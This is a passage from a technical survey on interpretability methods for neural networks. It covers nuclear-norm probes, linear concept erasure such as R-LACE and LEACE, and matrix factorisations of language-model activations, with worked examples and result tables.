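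Early in training, around epoch 30, examples that shared a colour or shape had similar activations anyway. In some models, the correlation between the similarity of two examples' activations and the number of attributes they shared was close to 1. By epoch 10,000, the activations had moved towards the collapsed arrangement. After centring, the early structure needs only four dimensions, one for colour and three for shape, whereas the collapsed arrangement, with eight equally separated labels, needs seven. So the low-rank structure was temporary in this case, and the rank was higher at the end of training.

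Zhao and colleagues saw the same rise and decline in two more complex languages, one with a fixed word order and very uneven category frequencies and one with a tree-shaped grammar, though the decline was incomplete in both. In the tree-shaped language, narrow models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the early structure. Larger models generally showed a higher early peak, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why the structure appears.

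They reproduced the effect in a model that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to unit length. They proved that the model's first gradient step favours the shared attributes, provided that each label has several contexts and the initial features are almost uncorrelated with the output weights. They also proved that any global minimum has the collapsed geometry. The early structure comes from words that the inputs share. The theory that treats activations as free variables ignores this overlap.

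These experiments repeat the same data for thousands of epochs, while language models train on most of their text about once. Training of a large model may therefore end long before the decline. Real text also contains many short contexts that recur with different next words, and nobody has measured how much these contexts contribute to the structure.

### Low-rank Jacobians

A nonlinear network $f$ can be locally low-rank even if no weight matrix is. Its Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, gives the best linear approximation to $f$ near $x$. If the Jacobian's nuclear norm is small, the output changes noticeably along only a few input directions.

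Penalising this norm directly requires an SVD of a large Jacobian at every training point. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, avoided this with the same factorisation idea. If $f$ applies $h$ and then $g$, the chain rule gives $J_f=J_gJ_h$, so

$$\|J_f\|_*\ \le\ \tfrac12\left(\|J_g\|_F^2+\|J_h\|_F^2\right).$$

Scarvelis and Solomon proved that for functions in this composite form, penalising the average of the squared Frobenius norms on the right is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm on the left. The squared Frobenius norms are much easier to estimate, because when small random noise is added to a function's input, the average squared change in its output is approximately the noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. They used this denoising-style approximation to avoid computing Jacobians, and applied the method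 to denoising and representation learning.

Low-rank Jacobians can also arise without a nuclear norm. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) studied datasets so thinly spread that a classifier can adjust its output at each training point independently. They limited the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian plus the squared size of the local offset. Under this limit, the classifier with the lowest loss has a rank-one Jacobian $c_ix_i^\top$ at each training point $x_i$. The output there is $J_f(x_i)\,x_i$ plus an offset, so any part of the Jacobian's rows orthogonal to $x_i$ increases the Frobenius norm without changing the output.

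Walker and colleagues built a regulariser, GrokAlign, to encourage this alignment. It sped up *grokking*, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. They also found that alignment decreased when they used augmentation to make the training data denser.

A rank-one Jacobian at every point doesn't imply a shared low-dimensional subspace, because the direction $x_i$ can differ for every input. Any function with a single output has a Jacobian of rank at most one everywhere, whatever its index rank. Finding directions that many inputs share requires combining the Jacobians across inputs, as in the definition of index rank.

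### From small models to large ones

The next-token theorems assume that activations can take any value, but in a real network all contexts share the same weights. In the experiments with artificial languages, these shared weights produced similarities that the simplified model doesn't predict. The attention theorems do keep the input vectors, but they cover only the training of a single layer with the rest of the network fixed. Results about global minima or vanishing weight decay also don't determine where gradient descent ends up on a non-convex loss, especially if training stops early.

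In attention, the architecture also limits the rank of $KQ^\top$ to the number of key dimensions, which developers usually set well below the width of the layer. A low-rank product in a trained model is therefore evidence of a nuclear-norm bias only if its rank is clearly below this limit. Even then, low-rank attention weights only mean that an attention head compares tokens along few directions, and the activations can still have full rank.

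Language models don't meet the assumption that there are at least as many dimensions as words. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that a model with too few dimensions keeps the concepts with the largest singular values, as PCA would. In their test with three dimensions and squared error, the model did keep the three largest. But squared error on $EH$ makes this a linear problem, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues stored more features than dimensions only when they had a ReLU at the output.

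The softmax in a language model also allows this kind of packing. If any number of words are spaced evenly around a circle and each context points towards its only possible next word, the correct word always has the largest logit. Scaling up the vectors then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero in just two dimensions. This needs enormous weights, because with 1,000 words the two largest logits differ by only 0.002%. Weight decay therefore discourages tight packing, but it doesn't rule out storing more features than dimensions.

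If large models use superposition, their activations can fill every available dimension even while training keeps the nuclear norm of the logits as small as it can. In that case, there is no low-dimensional subspace for the SVD to recover.

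## How are convex relaxations used to find a labelled concept?

Labels make structure much easier to find. Someone who knows which words are nouns, or which biographies describe women, only needs to find the directions that predict that label, and a linear probe can often detect one feature even when many others share the space. Researchers have used convex relaxations to limit the complexity of a probe and to find directions whose removal prevents every linear probe from predicting the label. Simpler methods have since largely replaced convex relaxations for both purposes.

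### Probes with a nuclear-norm penalty

High accuracy from a probe is weak evidence on its own, because a flexible probe can learn the task from its training labels. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, therefore measured accuracy and complexity together. Their linear probe multiplies an activation vector $x_i$ by a matrix $B$ with one row per label, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training minimises

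$$-\sum_i\log p(t_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\|B\|_*,$$

where $t_i$ is the correct label. This is convex in $B$, and the nuclear norm stands in for the rank of $B$, the number of independent directions the probe reads.

Varying $\lambda$ gives a range of probes. Those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity form the Pareto frontier. The area under this frontier, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives a single score called the hypervolume. Pimentel and colleagues cut the nuclear norm off at 400 to keep the area finite.

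They tested part-of-speech labelling and dependency arc labelling (naming the grammatical relation between two given words) in five languages. For each combination of task, language and representation, they trained 50 probes with the nuclear-norm penalty and 50 with a hard limit on rank. The representations came from BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, language models whose vector for a word depends on its context, and from fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. The baselines were random vectors and one-hot vectors, which encode only which word it is.

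With only the simplest probes, one-hot vectors performed best, and Pimentel and colleagues report that random vectors also almost always beat BERT. They call this result nonsensical and use it to argue against judging representations by simple probes alone. It occurs because a lookup table that returns each word's most common tag is already 86% accurate in English, so a simple probe can do little better than identify the word.

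Over the whole frontier the picture is different. These are the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labelling:

| Language | BERT, nuclear norm | BERT, rank | fastText, nuclear norm | fastText, rank | One-hot, nuclear norm | One-hot, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
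| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

BERT scores higher than one-hot vectors in every comparison, and random vectors never score above 0.63. But in Basque and Finnish, whether BERT or fastText scores higher depends on the complexity measure, so the relaxation doesn't always give the same ordering as the rank it replaces.

One reason may be that the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation vector lets the probe make the same predictions with $B$ halved, which halves the nuclear norm but doesn't change the rank. In these experiments, the one-hot baseline gave each word a vector that was trained along with the probe. The penalty didn't cover those vectors, so they could grow while $B$ shrank. Some of the baseline's advantage among "simple" probes is therefore probably an artefact.

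The paper also mistakenly calls a prior proportional to $\exp(-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|B\|_*^2)$ a Gaussian distribution over matrices, because it equates $\|B\|_*^2$ with $\mathrm{tr}(B^\top B)$. The trace is the squared Frobenius norm, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, whereas the squared nuclear norm is $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2$. For singular values 3 and 4, these are 25 and 49. They are equal only if $B$ has rank at most 1. A Gaussian prior corresponds to ordinary weight decay, so the argument doesn't justify interpreting the nuclear norm as a description length under a Gaussian prior. The experiments used the unsquared nuclear norm and don't depend on this claim.

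Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy and moved on to full dependency parsing, which requires finding the head of every word in a sentence. When they measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels, BERT scored 0.57 in English against 0.40 for fastText, and it was ahead in every language but Marathi. But when they used the nuclear norm instead, one-hot vectors still did best among the simplest parsers.

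Few papers seem to have used nuclear-norm probes since. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, baselines trained on random representations, and description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary weight decay, along with an $\ell_1$ penalty that selects individual neurons. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) limits rank by giving the probe only the leading principal components. This takes little compute, but it chooses directions by variance instead of by the labels.

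The trade-off still appears in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026), which trained probes to read a count from a language model's activations, with varying amounts of weight decay. Accuracy peaked at 0.671 with an average weight norm of 2,341, and fell to 0.633 without weight decay, with a norm of 3,440. The paper suggests that a probe needs large weights because the activations for neighbouring counts are close together. A penalty on any norm counts these large weights as complexity, even though the probe is just as linear as one that separates distant points.

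### R-LACE and the Fantope

Concept erasure edits activations so that a probe can no longer predict a label. Researchers have used it to reduce bias and to test whether a network depends on a concept. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier and projects the activations onto the space orthogonal to its weights. INLP repeats these steps because a new classifier can usually still predict the label after one round.

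Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for all the directions at once. Let $P$ be an orthogonal projection that removes $k$ of the $d$ dimensions. The aim is to choose $P$ so that even the best classifier $\theta$ does badly on what remains:

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \ell(y_i,\ \theta^\top P x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label and $\ell$ is a convex loss such as the logistic loss. (The paper writes the minimum first, which would let the projection respond to a classifier that has already committed itself.)

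Projections do not form a convex set. In two dimensions, averaging the projection that removes the first coordinate with the one that removes the second gives $\frac12 I$, which shrinks everything and removes nothing. R-LACE, the relaxed method, allows every average of projections. The resulting set is called the Fantope:

$$\mathcal F=\{P=P^\top:\ 0\preceq P\preceq I,\ \ \mathrm{tr}\,P=d-k\}.$$

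The eigenvalues can be anything from 0 to 1 as long as they sum to $d-k$. The paper gives the trace as $k$, but a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions has $d-k$ eigenvalues equal to 1. The matrix with trace $k$ is $I-P$, which projects onto the removed directions.

The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and one that changes $P$ to make the classifier worse. After each change to $P$, it projects $P$ back onto the Fantope by subtracting a constant from all the eigenvalues and clipping them to between 0 and 1, with the constant chosen so that they sum to $d-k$. For example, with $d=3$ and $k=1$, eigenvalues of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5 become 1, 0.7 and 0.3. At the end, a rounding step sets the largest $d-k$ eigenvalues to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives 1, 1 and 0 in this example. In a test with $k=6$, the paper reports six eigenvalues near 1 and the others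 near 0, as expected for $I-P$, so rounding changed little.

The relaxation makes the set of matrices $P$ convex, but the game is still not convex–concave, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe it that way, so the standard theory for such games doesn't cover it. For a fixed classifier, the loss is a convex function of $P$, and maximising a convex function is generally hard even over a convex set. Suppose two classes differ only in their first coordinate. The projection with diagonal entries 0 and 1 removes the difference completely. If the entries are 0.01 and 0.99 instead, a classifier can multiply its first weight by 100 and do as well as it did on the original data.

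In practice the objective didn't converge smoothly. The researchers periodically froze $P$, trained a classifier to convergence, and kept the $P$ that gave the highest loss. This worked well. They applied it to BERT representations of short biographies, reduced to 300 dimensions by PCA, and then trained a linear classifier to predict each person's profession:

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
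|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. The last column is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their true profession. R-LACE hid gender by removing one direction, while INLP had to remove about 100 directions, a third of the space, and lost 7 percentage points of profession accuracy. On GloVe word vectors, R-LACE again needed one direction, and INLP had not fully hidden gender after 20.

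### A closed form makes the game unnecessary

*LEACE* (2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier therefore does no better than if it made the same prediction for every input. If the means differ, some small change of the weights away from zero lowers the logistic loss.

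So for two classes, deleting the direction $v$ between their means is enough, without solving a minimax game. Ravfogel and colleagues had derived this direction for squared error, but used the relaxation for logistic loss. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that one projection along the mean difference hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

INLP can fail to remove a concept in one step. Suppose the class means differ by $v=(2,1)$, and the activations have variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The least-squares classifier divides each coordinate of $v$ by its variance, so its weights point along $(1,2)$. Deleting that direction leaves a mean difference 60% as long as before, which the next classifier can use.

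LEACE also hides the label with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two classes, with overall mean $\bar x$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$x\ \mapsto\ x-\frac{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x)}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\,v.$$

The fraction sets how much of $v$ to subtract, based on the classifier's direction. In the example, the average squared change is 2.5, compared with 3.4 for the orthogonal projection that deletes $v$. With more classes, LEACE rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the differences between class means, and undoes the rescaling. For $k$ classes, it removes at most $k-1$ directions. On the BERT biographies, it was about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

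The theorem shows that removing one direction is enough to hide any two-valued label, at least on the data used to find that direction. The earlier result that one direction was enough to hide gender is therefore not evidence of anything special about BERT. The same problem affects *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used R-LACE to remove a signal for whether a model's answer is correct. In five language models, scores fell from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5, which is chance, and the paper takes this to confirm that the subspace it identified is necessary. But removing some single direction would have produced that drop whatever the geometry of the concept.

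### Hidden from linear classifiers, not gone

A concept can be easy to decode even when its two classes have the same mean. For example, suppose a coordinate is 0 for one class and is equally often 1 or −1 for the other. Both means are 0, but two ReLU units can compute the coordinate's absolute value, which separates the classes perfectly. The later layers of a network contain many such units.

This happens in real representations. After R-LACE removed gender from the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still predicted it with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to fix this by playing the same game in a larger space of nonlinear features, defined by a kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two vectors). They then trained a network to translate the result back into ordinary vectors. Erasure with a polynomial kernel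 cut the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel to 59% on average, but a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for erasure.

LEACE has the same limitation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to erase facial attributes from the representations of four vision models, then measured how often a classifier ranked a random example with the attribute above a random one without it. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 (chance) on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new data. A small nonlinear network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

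Even the failure of a nonlinear classifier is limited evidence that a concept has been removed. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to prevent a classifier from predicting gender. By the end, this classifier's accuracy was below 55%, but new classifiers recovered gender over 99% of the time.

Nobody has a general way to remove nonlinear information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that LEACE reliably made features harder to learn, but that all the quadratic erasure methods it tested could backfire. *LEACE* conjectures that the general problem is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because a representation could in principle contain a concept in encrypted form.

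### Does the network use the concept?

Amnesic probing tests whether a network relies on a concept by erasing the concept inside the network and checking whether behaviour changes. The result can depend on the erasure method. With INLP, removing parts of speech from BERT had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6. *LEACE* repeated the experiment with its own method and found that the effect was mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. INLP had deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so much of the effect seen with INLP probably came from removing other information. Yet linear probes detect parts of speech most easily in the earlier layers, so high probe accuracy is a poor guide to where a network relies on a concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also examines alternatives to INLP.

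If a concept is erased at only one layer, later layers can compute it again. To prevent this, *LEACE* introduced *concept scrubbing*, which edits every layer in order and fits each edit to activations changed by the earlier edits. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on the directions that encode parts of speech.

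The scrubbing result is weaker evidence about parts of speech themselves. Scrubbing raised the largest Pythia model's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achievable by predicting from token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only its grammatical information could still have used those frequencies, so scrubbing must also have disrupted something else. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between activations raised the loss further, to 4.69.

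*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to scrub syntax from translation and semantic parsing models, and argued that any remaining nonlinear information should be negligible. Part of its evidence was that linear probes failed afterwards, but LEACE makes linear probes fail whether or not nonlinear information remains. The effect of scrubbing on the models' own output is more informative.

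Erasing one concept can also damage another that tends to occur with it. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays, where 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Any linear score for a collapsed lung will therefore normally differ between patients with and without tubes, and LEACE has to remove that difference. Erasing the tube lowered a linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731 (0.5 is chance). A variant that removes only the tube-related differences among patients with the same diagnosis kept the score at 0.865. Classifiers given the diagnosis detected tubes about equally well after either method (0.771 for LEACE and 0.767 for the variant). So most of the damage came from deleting information about the diagnosis, which did not hide the tube any better among patients with the same diagnosis.

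The biographies show a similar problem. LEACE cut the gender gap in profession predictions from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the profession classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. Men's and women's representations can have the same mean across the whole dataset but different means among nurses or among surgeons.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, includes LEACE and defines a concept's effect as the change in the model's predictions when LEACE erases the concept. This change includes part of the effects of any correlated concepts, and it can miss part of the concept's own effect if the model reads the concept nonlinearly.

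## What do matrix factorisations find in activations without labels?

Probes and erasure methods start from a concept someone has already named. Without labels, researchers factorise the activation matrix, $X\approx WZ$, and then work out what each atom means. The atoms they get depend on the constraints they place on $W$ and $Z$.

### What each constraint selects

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) describes several standard methods that solve this problem under different constraints. PCA requires orthogonal atoms. K-means clustering requires each column of the code to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it replaces every input with the centre of its cluster. Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in either factor, while semi-nonnegative factorisation allows them in the dictionary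 only.

Take three inputs: the two example features, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and their sum, $(1.6,0.8)$. With two atoms, the methods give:

| Method | Atoms |
|---|---|
| SVD (PCA without centring) | Along $(2,1)$ and $(1,-2)$ |
| K-means | $(0.8,0.4)$ and $(1.6,0.8)$ |
| NMF | One along $(1,0)$, the other anywhere from 53 to 90 degrees |
| Semi-nonnegative | Any pair whose wedge contains the angles from 0 to 53 degrees |

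K-means puts the first two inputs in one cluster and their sum in the other. Both of its atoms point along $(2,1)$, so the code shows how many features are present but not which. NMF recovers the first feature only because that feature lies on the edge of the nonnegative quadrant. Semi-nonnegative factorisation doesn't confine its atoms to that quadrant, so it needs a further condition to identify the true features. For instance, an $\ell_1$ penalty on the code favours the exact fit whose atoms span the narrowest wedge.

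Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for atoms whose code rows are statistically independent. Its standard form allows no more atoms than the activations have dimensions. Barez and colleagues report that early studies found no gain in interpretability over sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but that a 2026 version performed about as well as SAEs. *ICA Lens* (2026) found that directions with more strongly non-Gaussian activity tend to be easier to explain from the inputs that activate them most.

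### From image networks to mixed signs

NMF suits many image networks because a ReLU leaves no negative activations. It often isolates parts of an image, such as eyes and noses, because nonnegative factors can only add. Deep Feature Factorization (2018) treated each position in an image as a column of $X$, so each row of the code became a heat map over the image. CRAFT (2023) factorised the activations of image crops from one class to find concepts for that class.

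Transformer activations usually include negative numbers, but a product of two nonnegative matrices cannot, so the closest NMF can get to a negative activation is 0. Adding a large enough constant to every entry removes the negative values, but the atoms then have to reproduce the constant vector added to every input. Semi-nonnegative factorisation keeps the additive code without altering the data.

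Parekh and colleagues applied it to a model that writes image captions by feeding the output of an image encoder into the language model OPT-6.7B. For a word such as "dog", they collected images for which the model's caption and a human caption both contained the word. They recorded the activation at layer 31 of 32, at the position where the model predicted the word. They minimised essentially the SAE loss, but with no encoder or bias and only 20 atoms. To interpret an atom, they looked at the images that activated it most and the words it promoted when multiplied by the model's output matrix. The atoms for "dog" included ones for hot dogs, black dogs, puppies, long hair and dogs running.

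For test images, the researchers measured how well the words for the most active atom matched the image, using a standard image–text similarity score. They also measured what fraction of their words different atoms shared. The simple baseline in this table uses the longest activation vectors as atoms and assigns each test image to the closest one:

| Word | Match, random words | Match, simple baseline | Match, semi-nonnegative | Overlap, simple baseline | Overlap, semi-nonnegative |
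|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.610 | 0.371 | 0.086 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.622 | 0.177 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.619 | 0.107 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.452 | 0.146 |

Human captions scored between 0.73 and 0.80. The factorisation matched images only slightly better than the baseline on average, and worse for buses. Its clearer advantage was that its atoms differed from one another. K-means atoms had an overlap of 0.37 to 0.50. PCA atoms had almost none, but their words matched the images much less well. Parekh and colleagues did not intervene on the model, so these results describe its activations but don't show whether it uses the atoms.

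### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) ran the most detailed test of semi-nonnegative factorisation on language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They factorised activations inside the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. An MLP computes neuron activations $a_i$ and outputs $\sum_i a_iv_i$, where $v_i$ is a fixed vector for neuron $i$. Each column of $X$ contains the neuron activations for one token, so an atom is a weighted group of neurons. Summing the vectors $v_i$ with the same weights gives the direction that the group contributes to the rest of the network.

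The algorithm alternates between two updates:

$$W\leftarrow XZ^\top(ZZ^\top+\epsilon I)^{-1},\qquad Z\leftarrow Z\odot\sqrt{\frac{[W^\top X]_++[W^\top W]_-Z}{[W^\top X]_-+[W^\top W]_+Z}}.$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ and $[\cdot]_-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of each entry. The multiplication $\odot$, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. The first update is least squares, with a small $\epsilon$ for numerical stability. In the second, the numerator contains the parts of the gradient that increase a code entry, and the denominator contains the parts that decrease it. This update can't make any entry negative. For example, with the input $(0.6,0.8)$, the two true atoms and a starting code of $(0.5,0.5)$, it multiplies the entries by 0.87 and 1.12. The result is $(0.43,0.56)$, which is closer to the correct code $(0,1)$.

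At each step, the researchers also kept only the largest 1% of each atom's entries and set the rest to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, that leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons in each atom. This truncation can increase the reconstruction error, so the usual guarantee that the updates never increase it no longer applies.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva used 100 to 400 atoms on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with 200 generated sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts. A language model described each atom from the tokens that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The detection score compares the atom's highest cosine similarity with any token in each sentence, as the logarithm of a ratio between the two sets. More than 75% of atoms scored above zero. Layer averages in Llama ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first, or typical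 ratios of about 1.6 and 20 if the logarithms are natural.

These scores were similar to or higher than those of large public SAEs, and higher than those of SAEs with the same number of atoms and the same training data. The paper plots both comparisons but doesn't give the averages. Neither comparison is entirely fair to SAEs. The small SAEs were trained on 200 sentences, and many of their features were active too often or never. The test also compares activations with the atom, whereas an SAE detects its features with a separate encoder. When atoms overlap, the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from its atom.

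To test steering, the researchers amplified one atom while the model continued the text "I think that". A language model rated each continuation on how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, using the best setting for each atom. Semi-nonnegative factorisation beat both kinds of SAE at every tested layer of Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

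Still, its average scores in Llama were only 0.10 in the first layer and 0.45 in the best one, out of 2. For later layers, the researchers also based each description on the words that the atom's output direction raised or lowered most, so steering towards those words partly tests whether the direction does what its own weights imply. This affects all the unsupervised methods, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

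### Do the neuron groups form a hierarchy?

Shafran, Geiger and Geva then repeatedly factorised the dictionary itself, using fewer atoms each time. In GPT-2 Small, atoms for individual weekdays merged into atoms for the middle and end of the week, and then into a single atom for days in general. This is the reverse of the feature splitting seen in wider SAEs.

The weekday atoms shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven weekdays by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered those of other days in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved adjacent days, with Thursday's neurons also promoting Wednesday and Saturday's promoting Sunday. This is good evidence that, at least for weekdays, these neurons affect the model's output as their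 labels suggest.

A broader test used 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members. For each child atom, the researchers counted how many of the ten words it promoted most were among its parent's top 50. The average was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen atoms. They concluded that the hierarchy is a property of the model and not a product of the method. But a parent and its children share neurons by construction, so they should promote similar words even if the grouping is arbitrary. Comparing each parent with combinations of randomly grouped children would be a better control.

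### Many small factorisations instead of one

A single low-rank factorisation works poorly if different kinds of input vary in different directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided 120,000 GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional PCA within each. On new data, the clustered PCAs explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional PCA. The clustered version represents each activation with only a cluster label and 16 numbers, but it stores 4,352 vectors instead of about 256.

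Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, developed this idea at a scale closer to that of SAEs. Their mixture of factor analysers models activations as up to 32,000 overlapping regions, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions of variation $W_k$:

$$x\approx\mu_k+W_kz_k.$$

The method was trained on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. Some of the regions it learned covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered broad topics such as films. Rotating the ten directions in a region leaves the fit unchanged, so the method identifies a subspace for each region but no individual directions inside it.

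They tested whether the method could isolate a variable that the model uses, such as the continent a city is on. For each method, the test selects part of an activation, replaces it with the corresponding part from another input, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In this table, distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method, and the last row for each model tests which option the model picks in multiple-choice questions:

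| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2 | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2 | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2 | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
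| Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, and even PCA beat them on four. However, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues trained the mixtures for this test on the benchmark's training data, which gives the mixtures an advantage over SAEs trained on general text. They also used labelled examples to choose which atoms to use, so only the dictionary was learned without labels. In Gemma, the region centres alone were enough for the facts about cities, but accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80% to 39% without the directions inside each region.

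Steering by moving activations towards a region's centre achieved a median score roughly twice that of SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though one Llama layer was an exception. Prompting and a supervised steering method outperformed every unsupervised method. The researchers judged 96% of the mixture's reconstruction interpretable, weighted by size, against 29% for SAEs. They used different tests for the two methods, so this gap is harder to interpret than the steering results.

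In a related approach, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits the whole activation space into subspaces. One subspace consistently encoded the current token.

### Writing each input in terms of the others

Self-expressive methods use the inputs themselves as the dictionary, $X\approx XC$. The $N\times N$ matrix $C$ records how much each input contributes to reconstructing each of the others. If the data lie in several low-dimensional subspaces, it should be possible to reconstruct each input using only others from its own subspace, so $C$ can reveal the groups. Sparse subspace clustering puts an $\ell_1$ penalty on $C$, while low-rank representation uses the nuclear norm, as *LoomSC* (2026) summarises. A graph-clustering algorithm then divides the inputs into groups.

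Saini, Shiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations*, used a version with a closed-form solution:

$$\min_{C=C^\top}\ \|C\|_*+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|X-XC\|_F^2.$$

The best $C$ has the right singular vectors of $X$ as its eigenvectors, so the weight $c$ for each singular value $\sigma$ can be found separately by minimising $c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sigma^2(1-c)^2$ over $c\ge0$. The solution is $c=1-1/(\alpha\sigma^2)$, or zero if that is negative. With $\alpha=1$, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.5 get weights of 0.96, 0.75 and 0. In the matrix of inner products $X^\top X$, the same directions have weights of 25, 4 and 0.25. The low-rank penalty therefore gives almost equal weight to the directions it keeps.

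This can separate features that individual singular vectors mix. Suppose $n$ inputs contain only the feature $(1,0)$ and another $n$ contain only $(0.6,0.8)$. Without noise, $C$ approaches the projection onto the row space of $X$ as $\alpha$ grows. Its entries are $1/n$ within each group and zero between groups, even though the two features overlap.

Superposition breaks this separation. If $n$ more inputs contain a third feature, $(0,1)$, the entries between groups become $0.30/n$, $0.40/n$ and $-0.24/n$, compared with $0.50/n$ to $0.82/n$ within groups. The groups no longer have independent subspaces because three features share two dimensions.

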